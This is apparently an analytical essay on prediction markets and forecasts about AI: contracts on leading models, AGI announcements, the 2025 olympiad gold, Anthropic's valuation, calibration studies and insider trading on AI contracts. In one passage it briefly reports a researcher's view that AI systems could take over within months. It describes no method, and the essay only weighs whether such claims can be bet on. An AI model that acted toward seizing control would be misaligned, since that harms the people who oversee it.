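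Traders were offering nearly 60 cents for the Anthropic contract. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset was a new OpenAI coding model under the Codex brand. OpenAI had less than a 1% chance of leading Arena at the end of October, but the panel slightly favoured it to lead a coding test two months later. Readers can miss that difference when a headline only says "best".

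The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that had no Kalshi contract. If one of them wins, all nine listed contracts pay nothing, so the nine prices should add up to less than a dollar. Rescaling them to 100% will overstate every listed company's chances.

### Releases, valuations and laws

Contracts on release dates are easy to settle because anyone can check whether a model is available. In the first half of June 2026, Polymarket traders had put $225,000 into whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by 15 June, with the No side at 96%, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. Major launches can attract much more money. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. But these contracts are about public access, and a laboratory can use a model internally long before releasing it.

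Venues usually handle bets on a company's value by dividing the possible values into ranges and selling a contract on each. Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic's stock market debut covered eight outcomes, including no debut by the end of 2027, and had drawn $319,365 of trading by early November 2026. The most heavily traded range was $1.75 to $2.00 trillion, at 18%, while the range just below it was the favourite, at 65.5%. The displayed percentages added up to about 101%, but buying a Yes contract on all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14 for a guaranteed $1. A contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company on 30 June 2026 drew about ten times as much trading, $3.15 million, with Yes at 94%.

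Some financial contracts are about more loosely defined events. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket gave a 6% chance that "the AI bubble bursts" by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) took this to mean a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds". That doesn't follow, because AI shares could fall a long way without meeting whatever definition of a burst the rules contain, and the No side would still win.

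Contracts on regulation have the same weakness. In late April 2026, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* listed 96.9% next to "AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?". Readers would have to check the contract's rules to know whether this refers to a national ban, which would change the whole industry, or one county's vote to stop construction, which would be a minor local event. The largest sum listed for the contract was only $25,100. According to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, the price of a broader 2025 contract, on whether Congress would pass an AI law, slowly declined over the year.

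### Capability milestones

People have bet on AI results in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another set of milestone contracts pays if any model reaches a given score on Arena's text leaderboard by 31 December 2026. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* lists April prices of 54 cents for the 1,550-point contract, 26 cents for 1,600 and 10 cents for 1,700. On 24 November the top score was 1,539.

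A score of 1,600 describes how often people prefer one model to others, rather than its level of ability. On the usual chess scale, a model with 1,600 points would win about 59% of its comparisons with November's leader, possibly by writing more agreeable answers. Trading was also very thin. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows $95,000 in total trading across five contracts and $38 in the most recent 24 hours.

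Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, has questions on harder tests. One is about the highest score any system will achieve before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In early 2026 the combined estimate of 724 forecasters was 91.4%, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI.

### What counts as AGI?

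Kalshi sells contracts on when OpenAI will achieve AGI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, they pay if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has achieved AGI, and OpenAI is the only source used to decide the outcome. In April 2026 the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's contract for 2027, which also depends on an announcement, was at 16%.

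These are prices on a press statement. Let *a* be the chance that OpenAI builds AGI before the deadline, *r* the chance that it says so in time if it does, and *f* the chance that it makes the announcement without having built AGI. Leaving aside the distortions discussed earlier, the price is:

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose *r* is 50%. A price of 15 cents is then compatible with very different chances of AGI:

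| Chance of an announcement without AGI (*f*) | Chance of AGI at OpenAI (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 0% |

Neither *r* nor *f* is easy to estimate, because OpenAI has several motives. An announcement would bring publicity and could also have legal consequences. One outcome in Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* is that OpenAI announces AGI "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft". The contract also covers only OpenAI. In September 2026, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive believed AGI was already here, but his opinion could not settle the contract because he does not speak for OpenAI.

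Metaculus instead uses sets of tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to complete tasks that include solving the math section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes these as tasks that a typical college graduate could do easily.

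The question on "general" AI is much more demanding. The system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine and may send it images and audio as well as text. It must also average 90% on a broad exam of academic knowledge with no subject below 75%, solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and be able to control a robot to assemble a complicated model car. An AI that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot would fail.

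The table compares the announcement with the two Metaculus definitions. The Metaculus figures are from July 2026. Each range covers the middle half of the forecast, with a quarter of the probability before it and a quarter after.

| Event | Published figure | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Solflare, April 2026: 44% before 2030 | 44% |
| A system passes the "weakly general" tests | Metaculus: median 3 September 2027, range September 2026 to November 2029 | just over 75% |
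| A system passes the "general" tests | Metaculus: median 8 November 2030, range March 2028 to October 2036 | about 42% |

The last figure assumes that the probability rises evenly between March 2028 and November 2030.

The percentages in the right-hand column are for different events, so their average, 54%, is not the chance of AGI before 2030. Averaging a 60% chance of rain tomorrow with a 10% chance of a flood likewise gives 35%, which is not the chance of anything. The three AGI events need not happen together. OpenAI could announce AGI based on a system that cannot assemble a model car, or a Google system could pass every test while OpenAI announces nothing. The similar figures of 44% and 42% don't show that two groups of people agree, because they are answers to different questions, from different months.

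The months matter because the forecasts change quickly. In late February 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was April 2033, according to another page copied by Longterm Wiki, so the median moved almost two and a half years earlier in about five months. The forecast for weakly general AI has moved both earlier and later. It was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about two years later and January 2026 in early 2023. January 2026 has passed, and the median in July was 20 months after that date.

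Definitions have an even greater effect in surveys of experts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, adds that the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

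Forecasts can differ even when the criteria are identical. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money copy of the Metaculus question on general AI. In April 2026, with 23 traders, its answer was 2036, three years later than the Metaculus forecast from February. Part of the gap is probably because Manifold publishes an expected date, which is an average, while Metaculus publishes a median. A small chance of a very late arrival can make the average later without changing the median. For example, if five equally likely dates are 2029, 2031, 2033, 2040 and 2060, the median is 2033 but the average is between 2038 and 2039.

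The tests may also be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves Yes if its creator does not feel comfortable calling the first system to pass the tests AGI. It stood at 76%, but it had only seven traders and the outcome depends on one person's judgement. The worry is still reasonable, because forecasters wrote the tests before anyone knew what the systems that might pass them would look like.

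### When the outcome is unclear

An announcement of AGI could be much harder to judge than a leaderboard, which gives a winner at a fixed hour. Polymarket's rules for the AGI contract name official information from OpenAI as the main source but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of contract rules, gives the contract a C, partly because the rules allow several sources and include no instruction for cases where they conflict.

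Suppose that an OpenAI executive tells an interviewer that the company has "basically" built AGI, newspapers report it as an announcement, and OpenAI's press office calls it a figure of speech. The decision would probably fall to a vote of UMA's token holders, and traders have to price that vote in advance. If they see a 5% chance of a clear announcement and a 20% chance of an ambiguous remark that would win half of such votes, the contract is worth:

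0.05 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 cents

Two thirds of this price comes from the ambiguous remark. Ambiguity can also lower a price. A trader who saw the event happen but thinks the vote has a 10% chance of going against her should pay no more than 90 cents for a Yes contract.

The clearest example involving AI is the October 2026 split between Polymarket and Kalshi, which was not a formal challenge. According to DeFi Rate's records, none of Kalshi's listed models finished first in July or September either, after eleven straight months in which one of them had won. July's contracts had a volume of $1.69 million, and everyone who held a Yes contract to the end lost.

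A careful trader would allow for the chance that the winning model isn't listed on Kalshi. If Google has a 70% chance of leading, and there is a 60% chance that Kalshi lists its winning model if it does, then Kalshi's Google contracts should cost 42 cents in total. Someone who read that total as Google's chance of leading would be 28 percentage points too low.

Contracts on release dates and leaderboards mostly have precise terms. For AGI, markets have made the terms precise by replacing the event with something easier to check. The blogger Scott Alexander complained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that prediction markets cover few questions and are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The charge of gaming is unfair to the contracts on release dates and leaderboards.

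### Which claims about AI risk can people bet on?

The AI warnings circulating in late 2026 were specific enough to bet on. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The next table lists such claims, and some reassuring ones, with the closest contract or forecast for each.

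| Claim | Nearest contract or forecast | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028: 26% in April 2026 | Research could be automated without any announcement, or at another company |
| AI systems may take control within a year | None of the contracts above | |
| Governments will slow AI down | Data center moratorium; AI law in Congress | A law need not limit how powerful AI systems become |
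| AI is mostly a financial bubble | "AI bubble bursts" in 2026: 6% in October | Share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving |
| AGI is decades away | Metaculus "general" AI: a quarter of the probability is after October 2036 | Nobody has money at stake |

The claim about automated research seems the best candidate for a new contract, since it has a date and the winners could collect their money. But the research would happen inside a few companies, which would have the best evidence of how much of it their AI systems had done. Unless outsiders could inspect the work, the contract would pay out based on a company's own report, as the AGI contracts do now.

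A Metaculus question on how many people will be alive five years after AGI bears more directly on catastrophe. In early 2026 the median answer was 8.79 billion, from 41 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 forecasters for the question on the date of AGI. A high median can be consistent with a large risk of disaster. If every forecaster gave a 20% chance to human extinction and an 80% chance to ordinary population growth, the median would still be in the normal range. Each forecaster's probability that the population falls below, say, one billion would be far more informative than their median.

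## How accurate have the prices been?

Kalshi and Polymarket have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, so researchers can compare the prices with what happened. Very few of these contracts were about AI, so while large studies can show how well prices predict events in general, the record on AI consists mostly of individual cases.

### Prices weeks or months ahead

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested whether calibration depends on a contract's subject, the time left before it closes and the size of the trade. The analysis covered 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025.

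Le's main measure is the recalibration slope, which works with odds instead of probabilities. A price of 70 cents is the same as odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. If *p* is the price and *P* is how often events at that price happened, the slope *b* is the number that best fits this equation:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The full formula also has a constant, which corrects for contracts that pay out too often or too rarely regardless of price. If the constant is close to zero, a slope of 1 means prices are well calibrated. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often. A slope below 1 means prices are too extreme.

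On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before closing. The highest was 1.83, for political contracts about a week before closing. The table converts prices into probabilities with these two slopes, leaving out the constant.

| Price | Average contract, more than a month ahead (slope 1.32) | Political contract, a week ahead (slope 1.83) |
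|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 30 cents | 24.6% | 17.5% |
| 70 cents | 75.4% | 82.5% |
| 90 cents | 94.8% | 98.2% |

A political contract at 70 cents therefore corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Le also checked the prices without assuming a formula, and found that political events priced at 75 cents happened 88.6% of the time and weather events at that price 69.1%.

Le's six Kalshi subjects did not include AI. On Polymarket, contracts on technology launches fell into an "Other" category, along with celebrity events and internet memes, and Le did not measure that category's calibration. More than a month before closing, the slope differed widely by subject, at 0.96 for entertainment, 1.20 for finance and 1.74 for sport. An AI contract at 30 cents would have a true chance of about 31% if AI had the same slope as entertainment and about 19% if it had the same slope as sport. Le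 found that the patterns in some subjects poorly predicted the slopes in another, so readers can't apply a correction from politics or sport to AI with much confidence.

There is also less evidence than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of people may trade on one election, which has only one result. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades came from roughly 850 events. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error were about 50 times wider than they would be if every trade were independent, and about half of the variation in the slopes was noise. Le also left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the slopes don't show how accurate the cheapest contracts were.

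### Cheap contracts

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did study the cheapest contracts. They calculated what buyers on Polymarket would have earned by holding every purchase until the contract settled, before fees. For purchases below 10 cents, the answer depends on how one takes the average:

| What counts equally | Average return below 10 cents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% |
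| Every contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% |
| Every event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% |

An "event" in this table is a heading under which Polymarket lists related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. The average return can be negative across contracts but positive across events. Suppose one event lists ten cheap contracts that lose 20% on average, and five other events each list one cheap contract that gains 10%. The average contract loses 10%, since (10 × −20 + 5 × 10) / 15 = −10, but the average event gains 5%, since (−20 + 5 × 10) / 6 = 5. On Polymarket, cheap contracts did worse in events with many contracts, and worse still in the events on which people spent the most.

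These losses matter to bettors, but they imply only a small error for someone who just wants a probability. Across all the cheap contracts people bought, the share that paid out was 0.23 percentage points lower than the average price. Together with the loss of 19.35%, this implies that the average price was about 1.2 cents and that about 1% of the contracts paid out.

The technology category, with 3,656 settled contracts, comes closest to a result for AI, although it also covers other subjects. Purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% when every contract is weighted equally (interval −35.7% to −5.6%) and 18.9% when every dollar is weighted equally, though the second interval includes zero (−42.3% to +4.5%). Purchases at 90 cents or more earned about 0.8% under either weighting. A 20% loss on a 5-cent contract means that the event happens 4% of the time instead of 5%. This is a mild favourite-longshot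 bias. Bürgi and colleagues found a much stronger one on Kalshi, where contracts below 10 cents lost over 60%.

### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

The heads of Kalshi and Polymarket advertise their markets as sources of truth, and their case depends on the large sums people bet there. The Asterisk essay tests this claim. It started with about 194,000 markets, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026, and removed sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other subjects where forecasts seemed useful only to bettors. AI tools helped sort the rest. This left 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had settled.

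Among markets that lasted 90 days or longer, about a quarter of the total, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant link between trading and accuracy. Even in the longer markets, trading may not have caused the accuracy, because people may prefer to bet on questions with plenty of public information.

Most of the money bet on AI goes into short contracts, where more trading may not make prices more accurate. The monthly contracts on the best model, for example, attract millions of dollars. A contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI lasts long enough for more trading to help, but it has drawn comparatively little money.

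Large bets don't guarantee accurate prices either. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so the prices of the large trades were less accurate. The same comparison on Polymarket was inconclusive.

The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since, even though the exchanges have grown much larger. Thinly traded markets can miss sudden changes. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 drew about $8,000 each. One, on whether weekly cases in Germany would exceed 35,000 at the end of 2021, was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it settled as Yes.

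The essay does not compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus, because they had too few questions in common. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a rare case in which several venues had contracts on almost the same AI event.

### Gold at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its systems had solved problems at silver-medal level. People then bet on whether an AI would reach gold in 2025.

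The largest play-money contract, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had about 2,900 traders. It grew out of a public disagreement between two AI researchers, and it required an AI built before the contest to earn gold within the students' time limits. Its price moved a long way in both directions:

- In 2022, soon after the market opened, one user bet the price down from 58% to 40%, according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.
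- Around the beginning of 2025, comments on Manifold mention prices of 81% to 85%.
- On 12 July 2025, a few days before the contest, the price was 45%.

Traders had two reasons to become more doubtful that spring and summer. The first was that in March, leading language models scored under 5% on the contest that selects the US team for the olympiad. The models often gave correct answers on other mathematics tests, but this one required complete proofs. Within weeks, a newer Gemini model scored about 25%, which some traders took as a sign of rapid progress and others as a sign that the problems had leaked into its training data. The second reason was that nobody had heard of a company making an attempt. One trader wrote after the result that this had pushed the odds down to about 26%, from about 50% a week earlier.

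The silence turned out to mean very little. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July and Google followed two days later. OpenAI tested its model on its own, without entering the competition. Google was working with the organizers and, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), waited at their request until Monday to announce its result. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 of 42 points, and that the olympiad's coordinators graded the answers by the same criteria as the students'.

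The real-money price was lower for a different reason. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* drew $1 million from 929 traders. Its title and opening sentence referred to any AI winning gold, but its rules named two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, as the sources for the outcome. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the olympiad, but traders had to follow the link to learn this because Polymarket's rules did not mention it.

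Comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a contract without the open-source requirement, show how confusing this was. One user pointed out that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another replied that the real-money contracts were probably about an open-source AI. If both prices were right, the chance that a gold-winning system would also meet the extra requirement was:

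0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, or 43%

This looks too high, because the companies with the strongest mathematical systems usually kept them private. Some people who paid 30 cents may have read only the title. In the last trades on Polymarket, long after the two gold-level scores, Yes sold for a tenth of a cent. People who had bought Yes because they expected an AI to reach gold lost almost all the money they bet, even though they were right about AI.

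Another requirement had a similar effect within Manifold. In early July, its contract *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12%, with only nine traders. The model had to be public, or described in detail in a paper, before the contest. Manifold's main contract, which accepted a secret model, was priced about four times as high.

The Brier score shows how hard it is to grade these prices:

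| Price | Event in the contract | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, early 2025: 85% | An AI reaches gold | Yes | 0.02 |
| Manifold, 12 July: 45% | An AI reaches gold | Yes | 0.30 |
| Just before the result: 26% | An AI reaches gold | Yes | 0.55 |
| Real-money markets, spring: 30% | An AI wins under Polymarket's rules | No | 0.09 |

Prices usually become more accurate as the end approaches, but Manifold's did much better than a constant forecast of 50% half a year before the end and worse than it in the last days. The real-money traders scored well because a strict rule made their low price correct, so their score doesn't show that they understood AI better than Manifold's users did.

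*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* says that prediction markets gave gold a low probability. This is true of the final days and of the contracts with extra requirements, but not of Manifold's main contract for most of the year.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. Five solved problems were just enough for gold, so the same models could have missed gold if one more of the six problems had been that hard. Even a perfectly informed trader might therefore have hesitated to pay 90 cents.

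Polymarket kept the same two sources for the following year. In June 2026, its market *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* stood at 82%, and 99 traders had bet a total of $6,000. A later copy of the page shows 22%, with total trading of $10,000. Traders had probably noticed the rules again. Doubts about AI's ability are unlikely to explain the fall, since AI had already reached gold a year before.

### Anthropic's value

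Around the beginning of March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed the reaction in two markets. A contract on the trading site Ventuals tracks Anthropic's value until its shares are listed. The value it implied fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%.

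Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close that day, according to the Associated Press. That is 3.2 times the value Ventuals had implied in March.

The traders judged the news well. They thought the Pentagon's decision would do the company little lasting harm, and the blog's author had not expected this but found their reasoning persuasive. Polymarket's 83% also has a good Brier score of 0.03. But that contract did not measure how far above $500 billion the company would go, so the forecast looks accurate if judged by the contract alone and badly wrong if judged by the $550 billion figure.

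Even the $550 billion is not necessarily a mistake. The price of an asset is closer to an average over possible futures than to a prediction of the likeliest one. If traders saw a 10% chance of $1.75 trillion and a 90% chance of about $417 billion, the average would be:

0.1 × 1,750 + 0.9 × 417 = 550

One outcome is not enough to judge whether 10% was too low, but it shows how much a value can change in eight months and how little a reader can learn from a single figure about the range of possibilities.

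By early November, traders were much less uncertain. Those on Polymarket gave a 65.5% chance that the company would be worth between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion at its debut. Its value at the first day's close was at the very top of that range. The shares rose 17% that day, so the offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, at the very bottom. The traders were close by either measure, but whether the favourite won depends on which value the rules use and on the exact figure.

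### Forecasters who did not bet

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on a particular risk, such as AI or pandemics, or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

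Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
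| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Manifold's users did far better than the superforecasters on the olympiad. In the year of the tournament, the price of the main contract was at least 40% for a time, while the superforecasters gave 2.3%. The Brier scores are 0.36 for a price of 40% and 0.95 for the superforecasters. This favours betting, even with play money, but the result may have more to do with who took part. Many of Manifold's early users followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, and the same enthusiasm could have made them overconfident on other questions. The two questions may also have been worded differently.

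Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, the typical participant could not beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the current trend will continue. These methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant, but it did not clearly beat the method of extending the trend.

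The participants expected climate technology to develop faster than it did, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

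An earlier contest had produced the same result for AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and that the actual scores on tests such as MATH were at the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible. Entrants in the 2022 tournament could have known about the first of these surprises, but their forecasts were still too low.

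### How many outcomes would a fair test need?

If 20 unrelated AI contracts each cost 70 cents and the prices are perfectly calibrated, we would expect about 14 of the events to happen. By chance alone, the number could easily be anywhere from 10 to 18, or 50% to 90% of the total. Measuring the true frequency to within five percentage points would take about 320 contracts at that price.

AI events are also related to each other. If a new training method makes models better at reasoning, they will do better at mathematics, coding and reading, and the companies that build them will become more valuable. Statisticians express this as a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated events and 1 for events that always happen together. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, 20 contracts contain about as much information on calibration as this many unrelated ones:

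20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 3

The tournament shows how much the answer can depend on this. Treat each probability in the table as the chance that AI would progress at least as fast as it did. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' numbers imply that the chance of all four was:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000

If the outcomes were as closely related as possible, the chance of all four would be the smallest of the four numbers, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12, and a 1-in-12 result would not be remarkable. So the four results may be very strong evidence of poor calibration, or they may reflect a single surprise that affected all four.

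The monthly contracts on the best AI model have a similar problem. They produced only 15 outcomes from August 2025 to October 2026, and the leader in one month often leads in the next. The contracts will become a useful test if the exchanges keep offering them under the same rules for several more years.

The record also leaves out events that few or no people thought to bet on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There seems to have been no widely reported market price for such a proof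 beforehand, so it is not evidence for or against the markets' accuracy. A record limited to events that people thought to list will probably overstate how well prices anticipate unexpected ones.

### Do the errors lean one way?

In the cases above, people mostly underestimated AI. They did so for the test scores, the olympiad and, if one treats the March value as a forecast, Anthropic.

Forecasts have also erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. The Metaculus forecast from early 2023 for "weakly general" AI turned out to be too early. Polymarket's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* paid Yes if none of a list of dramatic AI events, such as a score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, happened in 2025. Yes last traded at 99.9 cents, so anyone who had bet that one of the events would happen lost. In April 2026, traders thought it slightly more likely than not that a model would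 reach 1,550 points on Arena by the end of the year, but none had done so by late November.

People may underestimate how fast AI improves on a single test and overestimate how soon one system will meet a long list of conditions or an unusually high threshold. That would explain most of these cases, but it is a guess from about ten outcomes, and a different ten might have shown another pattern. The contracts that attract the most money can't be used to test this explanation. If the price for Google is too low, the prices for its competitors are too high, and neither error shows whether people misjudged the speed of AI progress.

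The evidence therefore conflicts on whether to adjust a price up or down. Suppose a contract on an AI milestone several months away costs 8 cents. The studies of technology contracts and of long waits suggest that the true chance is lower, perhaps 4% to 6%. The tournament suggests that it could be several times higher, since superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four outcomes that all happened. No study has enough settled AI contracts to show which correction is better.

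Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions is little help in deciding whom to trust about catastrophe. In the tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero for every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score another set of questions in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

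## Who trades on AI events, and what may they trade?

When Manifold's price for an AI gold medal fell to about 26% in July 2025, traders did not know that OpenAI and Google were trying to win one, but some of the companies' employees did. If those employees had bought Yes contracts, the price would have been more accurate, but everyone who sold to them would have been betting against someone who knew far more.

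Most AI contracts have this problem because people at the company know a release date or a new model's test scores days or months before the public does, and the company itself decides whether to announce AGI.

### What insiders do to a price

In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom described how a dealer sets prices when some customers know more than he does. Suppose the public puts the chance of a model's release this month at 50%. Of every 100 people who trade, 10 work at the company and know the answer, and the other 90 buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, the dealer will meet 55 buyers, made up of the 10 insiders and half of the outsiders. If it isn't, he will meet 45. A purchase is therefore evidence that the release is coming, and to break even he must sell Yes at:

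55 / (55 + 45) = 0.55, or 55 cents

By the same reasoning, the dealer buys Yes at 45 cents. The 90 outsiders lose an average of 5 cents each, or $4.50 in total. That money goes to the 10 insiders, who gain 45 cents each, and the dealer breaks even.

If outsiders notice their losses and leave, the insiders become a larger share of the traders:

| Insiders and outsiders | Dealer buys and sells Yes at | Extra purchases needed to move the estimate from 50% to 90% |
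|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 45 and 55 cents | 11 |
| 10 and 45 | 41 and 59 cents | 6 |
| 10 and 10 | 25 and 75 cents | 2 |

The last column shows purchases minus sales. With more insiders, each trade carries more information and the price approaches the truth faster. But trading also becomes more expensive, which drives away more outsiders. If all the outsiders left, the dealer would sell only at $1 and buy only at $0, so nobody would trade and the price would carry no information. Insiders need outsiders to bet against, and AI markets are already small.

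Kalshi and Polymarket have no single dealer, but anyone who leaves a standing offer there takes the same risk as a dealer. If a trader offers to sell "GPT-6 by September" at 30 cents, OpenAI staff who have just seen a launch schedule with a release date before then can buy at that price, and the trader will probably lose money.

### Bets on OpenAI's products

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's summary, *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, gives no name, contract or sum of money. OpenAI reached its finding through an internal investigation. The finding deserves some weight because a company can check its employees' access to documents, but no court has tested it.

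The larger figures come from Unusual Whales, a financial data company that searched Polymarket's public trading records for suspicious patterns. The records show what each cryptocurrency wallet bought, but not who owns it. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the most striking group, 13 wallets opened within 40 hours of the public unveiling of OpenAI's web browser bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date. The average stake per wallet was about $23,800, while the median trade on Kalshi is $35.

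These figures do not prove that 60 OpenAI employees, or even one, placed the bets. One person can open 13 wallets. The owner could also be an employee's friend, a supplier or journalist with advance notice, or someone who found traces of the browser in public code, as the Harvard student Rishab Jain does with Gemini. Luck also explains some of the suspicious wins. If 2,000 new wallets each make one bet at 10 cents, and that price matches the true probability, about 200 will win, and anyone who starts by looking at winners will find all 200.

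Thirteen large bets on one launch in under two days are hard to explain by luck, although some later buyers may have copied earlier ones. Somebody probably knew the date. The trading pattern can't show who, or whether that person broke a duty to OpenAI, and Gizmodo's report does not connect the dismissed employee with these wallets.

### The Google engineer

Prosecutors have gone much further against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in a May 2026 press release, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, that he traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon" after looking up confidential data in an internal Google tool. He allegedly risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money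 laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has also sued him.

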